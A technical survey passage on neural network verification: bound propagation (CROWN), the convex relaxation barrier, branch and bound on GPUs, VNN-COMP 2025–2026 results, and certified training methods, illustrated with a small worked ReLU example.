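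Bounding one quantity takes one backward pass through the network, which needs about as much computation as a forward pass. But the lines depend on l and u for every neuron, and finding tight values for those takes a backward pass for each neuron. In a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, this takes the equivalent of more than 5,000 forward passes for the lower limits and as many again for the upper ones. The time grows with the square of the number of layers, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

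Even so, CROWN could certify a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method is still central to α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that recomputing every limit can take 10 seconds for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. Evaluating the stored linear functions on a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds.

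### How the slack grows with depth and width

To see how quickly slack in one layer grows in the next, feed the outputs y1 and y2 of two copies of f, each with its own inputs, into a third copy. The combined network computes the largest absolute value among four inputs, so its true maximum is still 1. The triangles put y1 and y2 anywhere between 0 and 2. In the third copy, y1 + y2 is never negative, so that ReLU is stable. But y1 − y2 lies between −2 and 2, and its triangle gives the bound

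(y1 + y2) + (y1 − y2)/2 + 1 − y1 = (y1 + y2)/2 + 1 ≤ 3

Each further level multiplies the bound by 1.5. After ten levels it is about 77, while the true maximum is still 1.

Wider layers can also loosen the bounds. If an output is the sum of 100 unstable ReLUs, each with input limits of −2 and 2, the triangles can overshoot by as much as 1 for each neuron, or 100 in total. Loose limits also make stable neurons look unstable. Since f never exceeds 1, a neuron computing ReLU(f − 1.5) always outputs 0, but a verifier that has only the bound f ≤ 2 must treat it as unstable and give it its own triangle.

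Weng and colleagues measured this on trained networks. For each of 100 images, they compared the largest change per pixel that Fast-Lin could prove harmless with the smallest change that an attack needed to produce a chosen wrong label. The true limit lies between these two values.

| Network | Certified change | Change found by attack | Ratio | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.129 | 4 | 0.16 s |
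| Digits, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.022 | 0.148 | 7 | 1.1 s |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 16 | 2.3 s |
| Photographs, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.024 | 14 | 26 s |
| Photographs, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.019 | 21 | 37 s |
| Photographs, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.022 | 16 | 11 s |

The attack could be partly responsible for these gaps, since it may miss smaller changes that also work. Weng and colleagues checked this on tiny networks with 20 neurons per layer, where Reluplex could find the exact answer. The attack's result was within 4% of the exact answer on networks with two layers and within 19% on those with three, while the certified change was 2.5 times too small with two layers and 3 times too small with three. At least on these networks, most of the gap came from the bounds.

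Weng and colleagues also proved that no fast method can avoid large errors on every network. The proof concerns the robustness radius, the smallest change to a network's inputs that alters its answer, measured by adding up the sizes of the changes to each input. It starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. They turn this problem into a network with one input per set and one hidden neuron per element. Setting an input to 1 selects that set. A hidden neuron outputs 1 if some selected set contains its element, and the final output is positive only if every hidden neuron outputs 1. Starting from all zeros, the smallest change that makes the output positive therefore equals the number of sets in the smallest cover.

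This version allows only inputs of 0 and 1, but a longer version covers all real inputs. Earlier work had shown that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest cover to within a factor slightly below ln n, where n is the number of elements. The same limit therefore applies to the robustness radius of a network with n neurons. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9. Like the other hardness results, this one is about the worst case.

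### The convex relaxation barrier

One possible explanation was that the fast methods take shortcuts. They replace the triangle's two lower sides with a single line and set its slope by a simple rule. If that was the cause, better algorithms might have closed the gap. In 2019 Salman and colleagues tested this by removing the shortcuts and solving the triangle relaxation exactly, however much computation it took.

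Salman and colleagues first proved that a large family of methods, including intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds, can do no better than a linear program with the full triangle for every neuron, because these methods relax each ReLU separately. Some researchers had instead worked on the dual problem, in which the solver attaches a penalty to breaking each constraint and adjusts the penalties to get the best bound. Salman and colleagues proved that the dual methods in their framework have the same limit.

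To find out how good the limit was in practice, they solved linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every neuron in each network, layer by layer, and then one more for each wrong label. In all, they solved around 100 million programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time.

Some of the results are for digit classifiers with only two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table gives the share of test images on which each method failed to prove robustness. The first column is the share for which an exact mixed-integer solver found a counterexample, so no sound method could have a lower share.

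| Training | Allowed change per pixel | Counterexample found | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Triangles, solved exactly | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Provable bound on worst-case error | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

Solving the triangles exactly helped, but left 65%, 82% and 72% of the gap between the fast bounds and the first column. On the adversarially trained network, at least 27% of all test images were proved robust by the exact solver but not by the best triangle bound. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

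In a second experiment, on ten images per data set, they compared the largest change that each method could certify with the smallest change that an attack needed to fool the classifier. For adversarially trained digit classifiers with 100 neurons per layer, the exact triangle bound fell short of the attack by 33% with two hidden layers and by 64% with nine. With nine layers of 500 neurons, it fell short by 79%. Attacks can miss smaller changes that would also succeed, so the relaxation may not cause the whole shortfall, but the trend matches the stacked example above.

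The barrier is a smaller problem for some networks than for others. The network in the last row of the table was trained to minimise a bound of this kind, and the triangle relaxation left only 2.8% of the images undecided. Salman and colleagues noted that a loose relaxation can still be useful if training produces networks on which it is accurate. Verifying networks trained in other ways requires a stronger method.

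### Relaxing several neurons at once

In the example, the triangles are loose because they treat the two ReLUs separately. At the point (0, 0), both ReLUs output 0, but each triangle allows an output of 1. For the first triangle, this is halfway between the outputs at x1 + x2 = −2 and x1 + x2 = 2, and the second works the same way with x1 − x2. Separate triangles don't account for the fact that the two neurons cannot both be at their extremes, since x1 − x2 is 0 whenever x1 + x2 is 2 or −2.

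A constraint on both outputs can include it. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the sum of the two outputs is

h1 + h2 = x1 + (|x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2|)/2

The fraction on the right equals the larger of |x1| and |x2|, which is at most 1, so h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + x1 everywhere on the square. Substituting this into f = h1 + h2 − x1 gives f ≤ 1. This bound is exact and proves the specification f ≤ 1.5. In a network this small, the joint constraint is effectively the property itself. In a deeper network, such constraints tighten the limits passed to later layers. With a joint constraint at each level, the bound on the stacked network stays at 1 instead of growing to 77.

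*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a relaxation that still handles neurons one at a time but relates each output to all of the neuron's inputs, rather than only to their weighted sum. This relaxation is tighter than the triangle, and on standard test networks a fast method based on it gave tighter bounds than the best possible triangle bound. In the example, however, it still allows both outputs to be 1 at (0, 0), so the limit on f stays at 2.

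Joint constraints take a lot of computation because there are so many possible groups of neurons. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and each group of k neurons can have up to 2^k combinations of cases. Practical tools therefore limit the size and number of the groups. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, add joint constraints for only a few neurons. They choose these neurons with rules that verifiers already use to decide which neuron to split into cases, reasoning that separate relaxations work worst for the neurons these rules select. Marabou with this method solved 49% more queries than standard Marabou, with 17% less running time. The tests covered only local robustness of fully connected digit classifiers.

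Joint relaxations can also exactly describe some functions that triangles cannot. The maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1 can be written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The triangle gives an upper limit of 1.5 for this network, while a joint constraint gives the correct limit of 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof that the triangle cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs. The difference is smaller for functions of one input. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every convex function of one input made of straight pieces can be computed by some network with exact triangle bounds. Joint relaxations extend this to all such functions, convex or not, using a single layer.

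For general networks, however, Mao and colleagues proved that joint relaxations also have a limit to their precision, even if they cover every neuron in a layer perfectly. In their example, the first layer has two outputs, u1 and u2, which can take any non-negative values that add up to at most 1. Either one can also go up to 2 if the other is 0. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is never less than 1 on these values. But the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both reachable, and any set of linear constraints that allows them must also allow their midpoint, (1, 1), where the rest of the network gives 0. So no such relaxation can prove a lower bound above 0, while the true minimum is 1. Multiplying the final weights by a large number makes this error arbitrarily large.

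Considering several layers together does not remove the barrier either. Mao and colleagues proved that a relaxation that covers any fixed share of the layers below 100% at a time, even 99%, still fails on some networks. Their construction inserts layers that copy their input unchanged, which keeps the two important parts of the network too far apart for the relaxation to cover both. They also proved that every network has an equivalent version on which the best joint relaxation of each layer is exact, but building that version is impractical because it requires already knowing the exact answer. A verifier can instead split the problem into cases. With the best joint relaxation, it never needs more cases than with triangles and sometimes needs exponentially fewer.

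## From 2018: branch and bound on graphics processors

Branch and bound splits a problem into cases, bounds each case with a fast method, and splits again only where the bound is inconclusive. This helps because a bound that is too loose for a whole problem is often tight enough for part of it. In 2018 Rudy Bunel and colleagues showed that the existing exact solvers, although built from very different parts, were all forms of branch and bound. Later verifiers bounded the cases by bound propagation instead of linear programming, which let a graphics processor (GPU) handle thousands of cases at once. The most successful verifiers of 2025 and 2026 work this way.

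### The loop

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, write the method out in its basic form:

1. Put the whole problem in a queue.
2. Take a case from the queue and compute a bound for it.
3. If the bound proves the specification for that case, discard the case.
4. If not, choose an unstable ReLU and add two cases to the queue, one where its input is at least 0 and one where it is negative.
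5. Repeat until the queue is empty, which proves the property for every allowed input.

When a case fixes every ReLU, the network is linear in that case and needs no relaxation. If the bound still fails, the property is false. The method is therefore complete.

The small network from the first section, f = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1, never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives only f ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the specification f ≤ 1.5. Suppose the verifier splits the first ReLU and relaxes the second, whose output is at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1.

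- If x1 + x2 is at least 0, the first ReLU outputs x1 + x2. Adding the terms gives f ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which reaches 2 at the point (1, 1).
- If x1 + x2 is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0. Then f ≤ 1 − (x1 + x2)/2, which reaches 2 at (−1, −1).

The split has not helped, because x1 − x2 still ranges from −2 to 2 in both halves of the square, so the second triangle is as loose as before. Splitting the second ReLU as well leaves the four linear cases from the first section, each with a bound of 1. The proof is complete after seven bounds: one for the whole problem, two for the halves and four for the final cases.

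A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. Cutting the square into four quarters makes one ReLU stable in each quarter, and the triangle for the other one then gives f ≤ 1.5, which is just enough. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as those of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which have five. It is impractical for images, because halving the range of all 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph produces 2^3,072 pieces.

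### A billion cases from 60 ReLUs

The sum of n separate copies of f, each with its own two inputs, has 2n ReLUs and never exceeds n. The specification is that the sum never exceeds 1.5n.

Each copy adds 2 to the bound until the verifier has fixed both of its ReLUs, and 1 after that. If the verifier has fixed both ReLUs in k of the n copies, the bound is 2n − k, which is at most 1.5n only when k is at least n/2. So every case the verifier can discard fixes at least n ReLUs. Such a case covers at most one in 2^n of the possible combinations, and every combination occurs for some input, so the verifier needs at least 2^n cases. For 30 copies, with 60 ReLUs, it needs at least 2^30, or about a billion, cases.

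A bad order of splitting makes this much worse. If the verifier splits the first ReLU of every copy before the second ReLU of any, the 30 copies produce 2^45 cases, or about 35 trillion. A joint constraint on the two ReLUs in each copy, like the one in the previous section, lowers each copy's bound to 1 and the total to n, which proves the property without splitting.

### Tuning the bounds on a GPU

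A linear-programming solver takes a long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before, so its work is hard to spread over the thousands of small processors in a GPU. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly. All cases also share the network's weights and differ only in the lines that replace the ReLUs, so the GPU can stack many cases and bound them in one pass.

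Zhou and colleagues measured the difference in speed on a related task, tightening the limits on neurons during branch and bound. The commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round even when they stopped it after ten iterations. Their own GPU procedure took 0.0028 seconds, and both had a mean error below 0.001.

Plain bound propagation is less precise than a linear program, but two additions recover much of the lost precision. One, α-CROWN, tunes the slope of the line below each unstable ReLU with the gradient methods used in training. It can stop at any time because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. In the example, tuning the slopes raises the lower bound from −1 to the exact value of 0 without any splitting.

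*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) compared the bounds with and without tuning on ten images of handwritten digits. When each pixel could change by 0.1, tuning increased the time from 0.002 to 0.11 seconds and reduced the average error only from 42.7 to 35.5, so the relaxation was still loose. When each pixel could change by 0.01, tuning barely reduced the error, from 0.472 to 0.467.

The other addition, β-CROWN, lets bound propagation use the splits. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, plain bound propagation treats each neuron separately and has no way to pass on a constraint such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, so a split may not tighten the bound. Take the case where both ReLUs of the example have positive inputs. There f = x1, and the smallest value of x1 on the square is −1, which is worse than the bound of 0 that α-CROWN finds without splitting. But inputs in this case satisfy both x1 +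 x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. β-CROWN subtracts a multiple of each:

f ≥ x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2), with β1 and β2 at least 0

For inputs that belong to the case, this can only lower the value, so the minimum of the right-hand side over the whole square is a valid lower bound for any choice of multipliers. With β1 = β2 = 1/2, everything on the right cancels and the bound is 0, which is exact. The verifier tunes the multipliers together with the slopes.

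### Clipping the input region

Recomputing every neuron's limits in every case would take too long, so verifiers usually computed them once, before any splitting, and tuned only the final bound. Because those limits cover the whole input region, they are wider than a smaller case needs. Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 method by Zhou and colleagues, tightens them using linear constraints that the verifier already has.

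In the example, the case x1 + x2 ≥ 0 had the bound f ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 after the first split. An input can break the specification f ≤ 1.5 only where this bound exceeds 1.5, which requires x1 + x2 > 1. Since neither input can be more than 1, both must be positive, and the verifier can shrink the square to its upper right quarter. There x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1 instead of −2 and 2. The tighter triangle gives f ≤ (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. The same argument covers the other half of the square, so the proof needs two cases instead of four.

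This version, which Zhou and colleagues call relaxed clipping, shrinks the box of inputs and then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds on the smaller box. Complete clipping is more precise and takes longer, because it tightens each neuron's limits directly. Suppose the verifier wants the smallest value of a·x + c over a box with centre m and half-width r, given that g·x + h ≤ 0. With a multiplier β, as in β-CROWN, the answer is the largest value, over all β ≥ 0, of

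(a + βg)·m − |a + βg|·r + c + βh

This is a piecewise linear function of β. If no input in the box meets the constraint, the verifier discards the case. Otherwise, the function has a single peak, either at β = 0 or where an entry of a + βg changes sign. The verifier finds the peak by sorting the values of β at which the signs change, which takes little more time than reading the inputs. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

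Zhou and colleagues report up to 96% fewer cases on some benchmarks. According to the developers' entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the method cut both the number of cases and the running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a controller. But clipping saves nothing on the sum of 30 copies, because the other copies can still break the bound when one has a low value.

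### Cutting planes and learned clauses

A cutting plane is a linear inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation do not. The joint constraint in the example is a cutting plane. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN, includes GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes to bound propagation, and BICCOS, which derives them from branch and bound.

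The verifier can derive new constraints from cases it has finished. Suppose it has proved the property whenever ReLU 1 is on and ReLU 2 is off. The mixed-integer encoding sets a = 1 for a ReLU that is on and a = 0 for one that is off, so any remaining counterexample must satisfy a1 − a2 ≤ 0. This inequality also excludes fractional values such as a1 = 0.8 and a2 = 0.3, so it can tighten the bounds of cases that the verifier has not yet reached.

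NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, takes the same idea from SAT solving. It treats the two cases of each ReLU as the two values of a true-or-false variable. When bounds on the network show that a combination of cases cannot contain a counterexample, NeuralSAT records a clause that forbids the combination. The clause is most useful when only a few of the splits caused the contradiction, because a short clause rules out many combinations. In the sum of 30 copies, every contradiction involves at least 30 splits, so each clause rules out at most a billionth of the combinations, and learning clauses cannot bring the count below a billion.

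### Choosing splits and skipping cases

The choice of which ReLU to split can change the number of cases by a factor of thousands, as in the bad ordering above. The BaBSR rule quickly estimates a score for each unstable ReLU and splits the one with the highest score. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these scores to shortlist splits, tries each one, and keeps the one that tightens the bound most. FSB would not help with the sum of 30 copies, because no single split changes the bound.

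*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks two splits ahead, which can reveal that a pair of splits works well together. Because trying so many combinations takes time, the method does this only for the first few levels of splitting, where a bad choice affects everything below. In Marabou, it scores a split by how many other ReLUs the split settles. If the split settles a of them in one half and b in the other, its score is ab/(a + b + 1). A split that settles five in each half scores 2.3, while one that settles nine in one half and one in the other scores 0.8. The lower score reflects the risk that the harder half will need many more splits.

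Lookahead increased the number of questions that Marabou solved on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235. On another, it increased the number from 82 to 94 out of 120 with one base rule and left it at 80 with a different one. On sets of 500 questions about digit classifiers, the change ranged from three fewer solved to eleven more. With lookahead, one hard question took 66 seconds instead of 538, while an easy one took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2.

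α,β-CROWN tries an attack and an unsplit bound before it starts splitting. Adding lookahead made its splitting phase 15% to 24% faster on six image classifiers but let it solve only two more questions in total. The smaller gain is unsurprising because FSB already looks one split ahead.

Ren and colleagues reduce the work along each path of splits. Bounds normally improve as a path gets longer and eventually become conclusive, but the ordinary loop computes a bound at every step. Their method fixes several ReLUs at once, in steps of increasing size, until the bound succeeds. It then searches back for the shortest path that works, because a case with fewer fixed ReLUs covers more inputs. A refined version uses the bound's rate of improvement to predict that length. On 500 questions about five image classifiers, the method cut the average time by 17% to 30%.

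It relies on bounds rarely getting worse after a split, which α,β-CROWN does not guarantee. Ren and colleagues found that more than 97% of paths showed no worsening of the bound for four of the networks, compared with only 72% for the fifth.

Li and colleagues instead worked on finding counterexamples and near misses. In local robustness, the margin is the right label's score minus a wrong label's, and the property holds if the smallest margin is positive. Bound propagation gives a lower limit on the smallest margin, and any actual input gives an upper limit. Gradient-based attacks often get stuck far from the true minimum.

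Their tool, E-Globe, represents an unstable ReLU exactly, with input z = p − q and output p, where p and q are at least 0 and their product is 0. A nonlinear optimiser then searches for the smallest margin. Each solution that satisfies these conditions is a real run of the network, so its margin is an upper limit on the true minimum. On 100 colour photographs with pixel changes of up to 0.03, this method found an upper limit for every image, on average 0.003 above the true minimum. A standard attack found one for 42 images, on average 0.204 above. Reusing the previous solution after each split made the search two to five times as fast.

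E-Globe stops when the two limits are close enough, so it may not reach an answer if the smallest margin is near zero. On a photograph that took a mixed-integer solver more than 2,000 seconds, E-Globe was up to hundreds of times faster, depending strongly on how close the limits had to be. It also favours splits that match the pattern of ReLUs in the best solution so far, but Li and colleagues tested that rule on only this image.

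### The yearly competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related questions. The time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours, although two of the 2026 benchmarks exceeded this limit, with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours.

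The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon computers. Each team chooses one of three machines that cost the same: one with 64 processor cores and no GPU, one with 32 cores and a newer GPU, or one with 8 cores and an older GPU. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools ran on the machine with the newer GPU.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing for a timeout. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score proportionally. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks. Tools have earned no extra points for speed since 2025.

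In 2025, α,β-CROWN won the regular track, which had 16 benchmarks. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, third, followed by CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. In 2026 the regular track had 3,373 questions across 24 benchmarks, giving a highest possible score of 2,400.

| Tool | Team | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and others | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
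| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | CEA-List | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | University of Kent | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | Vanderbilt University | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |
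| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| ACT | University of New South Wales | 650.3 | 799 | 759 |
| nnenum | Stony Brook University | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |
| Agate | Independent | 0 | 254 | 0 |

SobolBox only samples inputs and optimises from them, so its 204 claimed proofs are confident guesses. Agate lost its points because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. α,β-CROWN also won the extended track of six benchmarks with a full score of 600, ahead of Vibecheck (574) and PyRAT (478).

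Two people at Stony Brook built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including tuned slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. It finished less than 3% behind a tool that many researchers had developed over years.

SuperSimple does no splitting, so its results suggest how much splitting adds. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if these fail. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Splitting mattered little on a benchmark of malware classifiers, where SuperSimple found 120 proofs and the winner found 121.

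Ladner and colleagues conclude, as the organisers did the year before, that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. For future contests, they suggest benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year, less tuning of tools to individual benchmarks, and stricter checks for wrong answers.

### ACAS Xu in 2017 and 2026

The aircraft networks allow a direct comparison over nine years, because the 2026 competition used the ten properties that the Reluplex team wrote in 2017. PyRAT, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN each settled all 186 questions within the 116-second limit.

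| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 2.7 hours on average for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 1.1 to 2.8 seconds for each of 45 networks |
| No "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead | 11 minutes on average for 42 networks | 0.8 to 3.3 seconds for each of the same 42 |
| The slowest proof of 2017 | 50 hours | 10 seconds |
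| No strong turns when the vertical separation is large | No answer | Counterexample in 1.8 seconds |

Some of the gain comes from newer hardware, but GPUs do not explain most of it. nnenum, which ran on 64 processor cores without a GPU, needed 36 seconds for the proof that had taken Reluplex 50 hours. Developers also had years to adapt their tools to these particular networks.

### Why solved counts do not measure scale

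α,β-CROWN answered 94% of the questions on the regular track in 2026. This figure depends heavily on which questions the organisers included. Participants and outside researchers propose the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, one of them with outside collaborators. A benchmark that no current tool can handle gives participants little reason to vote for it.

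Small networks also account for a large share of the questions. One sentence-classification benchmark supplies 1,080 of the 3,373. Its networks have about 4,000 parameters and take 30 inputs, because a separate language model, which the verifier does not examine, first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The final score corrects for this by weighting benchmarks equally, but the count of solved questions is not adjusted.

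The people who propose benchmarks also filter them for difficulty. For the two sets of larger image classifiers, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that plain CROWN could verify. As a result, SuperSimple proved none of the 200 properties in one of these sets, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

Another benchmark uses six image classifiers whose training makes them easier to verify. Its author, Konstantin Kaulen, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and it ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 questions. Kaulen then chose 60 questions for the benchmark, taking 30% of them from those timeouts, and α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the 60. Neither figure measures what share of questions it would solve on networks trained only for accuracy.

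Tuning makes the results still harder to generalise. Teams choose the settings for their own tools, and NNV, for example, uses different solving strategies for different benchmarks. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. The competition scores probably overstate what someone with a new network would get, because that person would have to find good settings without a team of experts.

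The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. ReluSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing the function it computes. Large networks become manageable to verify when the input can change only slightly. The MetaRoom benchmark has networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but its problems involve camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Out of 100 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 93 and found counterexamples to six.

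The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed for it. Some allow changes to only one or a few pixels, and others to all 150,528 input values. When only a few pixels change, most neurons stay stable, so the verifier has few to split despite the network's size.

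## From 2018: training networks that are cheaper to verify

In tests by Tjeng and colleagues, proof time depended heavily on how the network was trained. From 2018, researchers worked on training methods that make the proof easier. The resulting networks are less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the drop in accuracy grows quickly with the size of the input change they must withstand.

### The cost of training against attacks

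Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Robust training reduces the loss at the worst input near each example:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x ]

Here θ is the weights, x a training image, y its label, L the loss and ε the largest allowed change to any input value. Finding the exact inner maximum is as hard as verifying the network, so every practical method approximates it.

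Adversarial training uses an attack to estimate the inner maximum. The attack starts from a random allowed point. Each step moves every input value a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, then returns any value that has passed the limit to the limit. A step takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Updating the weights takes one more of each, so training with a k-step attack needs k + 1 pairs of passes per update, where ordinary training needs one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for the usual ten-step attack at nine times that of ordinary training.

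One common shortcut is to attack with a single step, which needs only two pairs of passes, but the network can learn to resist that step while remaining vulnerable to longer attacks. Another is to use each backward pass to compute gradients for both the input and the weights.

Training takes a lot of computation even with efficient settings. Bartoldson and colleagues studied CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Their best network resisted AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on 74% of the test images, up from 71% for the previous best. Training it took 300 million generated images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

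To see how far scale could go, they trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters and fitted the loss with the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains, and the fit predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10^30 operations, or a billion times the compute of their best network. People also scored about 90% in a small test, because the attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted.

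Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found a similar drawback for language models that classify text, for example as spam. The attacks added a short string of misleading text to the end of the input. In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall. When attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker's success rate rose at every model size tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage, but only if that trend continues beyond those sizes.

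None of this produces a proof. An attack finds one bad input, and its loss is only a lower limit on the worst case.

### Interval bounds as a loss

Certified training uses an upper bound on the inner maximum, which is the highest loss on any allowed input. A bound-propagation method computes a lower bound on the correct label's margin over each wrong label, and the loss calculated from these lower bounds is the upper bound. If training makes all the lower bounds positive for an example, the network is provably robust on that example.

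Interval bounds are the most popular choice, partly because they are fast to compute. The small network from the first section, f = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1, shows how training can reduce them. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the interval bound on f is 5. Suppose training lowers the constant in the first ReLU from 0 to −2. Its input then lies between −4 and 0, so the neuron is always off, and the bound falls to 3. But the network's output at (1, 1) also changes, from 1 to −1. The inactive neuron fits a finding of *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, that certified networks have fewer active neurons.

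Interval bounds are very loose at first, so training starts with ε at 0 and raises it gradually. The first version, from 2019, took hundreds of passes through the data to reach the full ε, according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. It also minimised κ·(ordinary loss) + (1 − κ)·(bound loss) while κ fell from 1 to 0.

The loosest bounds have usually trained better networks than tighter ones, contrary to what researchers expected. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) attributes this to the smoothness of the loosest bounds. CROWN, for example, bounds an unstable ReLU from below with a line whose slope can switch abruptly. If the ReLU's input lies between −2 and 1.99, the line is flat, and the lower limit on the output is 0. If the upper end is 2.01, the line has slope 1, and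 the limit drops to −2. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the loss jump, which gradient-based training handles badly. Interval bounds, the loosest kind, change gradually. Training on them also makes them more accurate, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training on interval bounds alone restricts the network more than the property requires, because the bounds are far above the network's true worst-case loss. Later methods train on a value between the lower bound from an attack and the upper bound from the interval method.

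- CROWN-IBP keeps interval bounds for the hidden layers and makes one backward CROWN pass for the output. It can shift towards plain interval bounds as ε grows.
- SABR runs an attack first, then computes interval bounds only on a small box around the point that the attack found.
- MTL-IBP computes both losses and minimises α·(bound loss) + (1 − α)·(attack loss).

On f, an attack finds the true maximum of 1, for instance at (1, 1). A SABR box with a tenth of the full width covers the inputs between 0.8 and 1, and its interval bound is 2 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 1.4. If the loss were the output itself, MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 would also give 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Both values are far below 5, the interval bound over the full input box.

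Neither value is a valid bound in general, so a low training loss does not verify the network. Verification is done by running a complete verifier on the trained network. Set-based training instead propagates zonotopes, and the verifier CORA can train networks this way by passing batches of zonotopes through them on a GPU.

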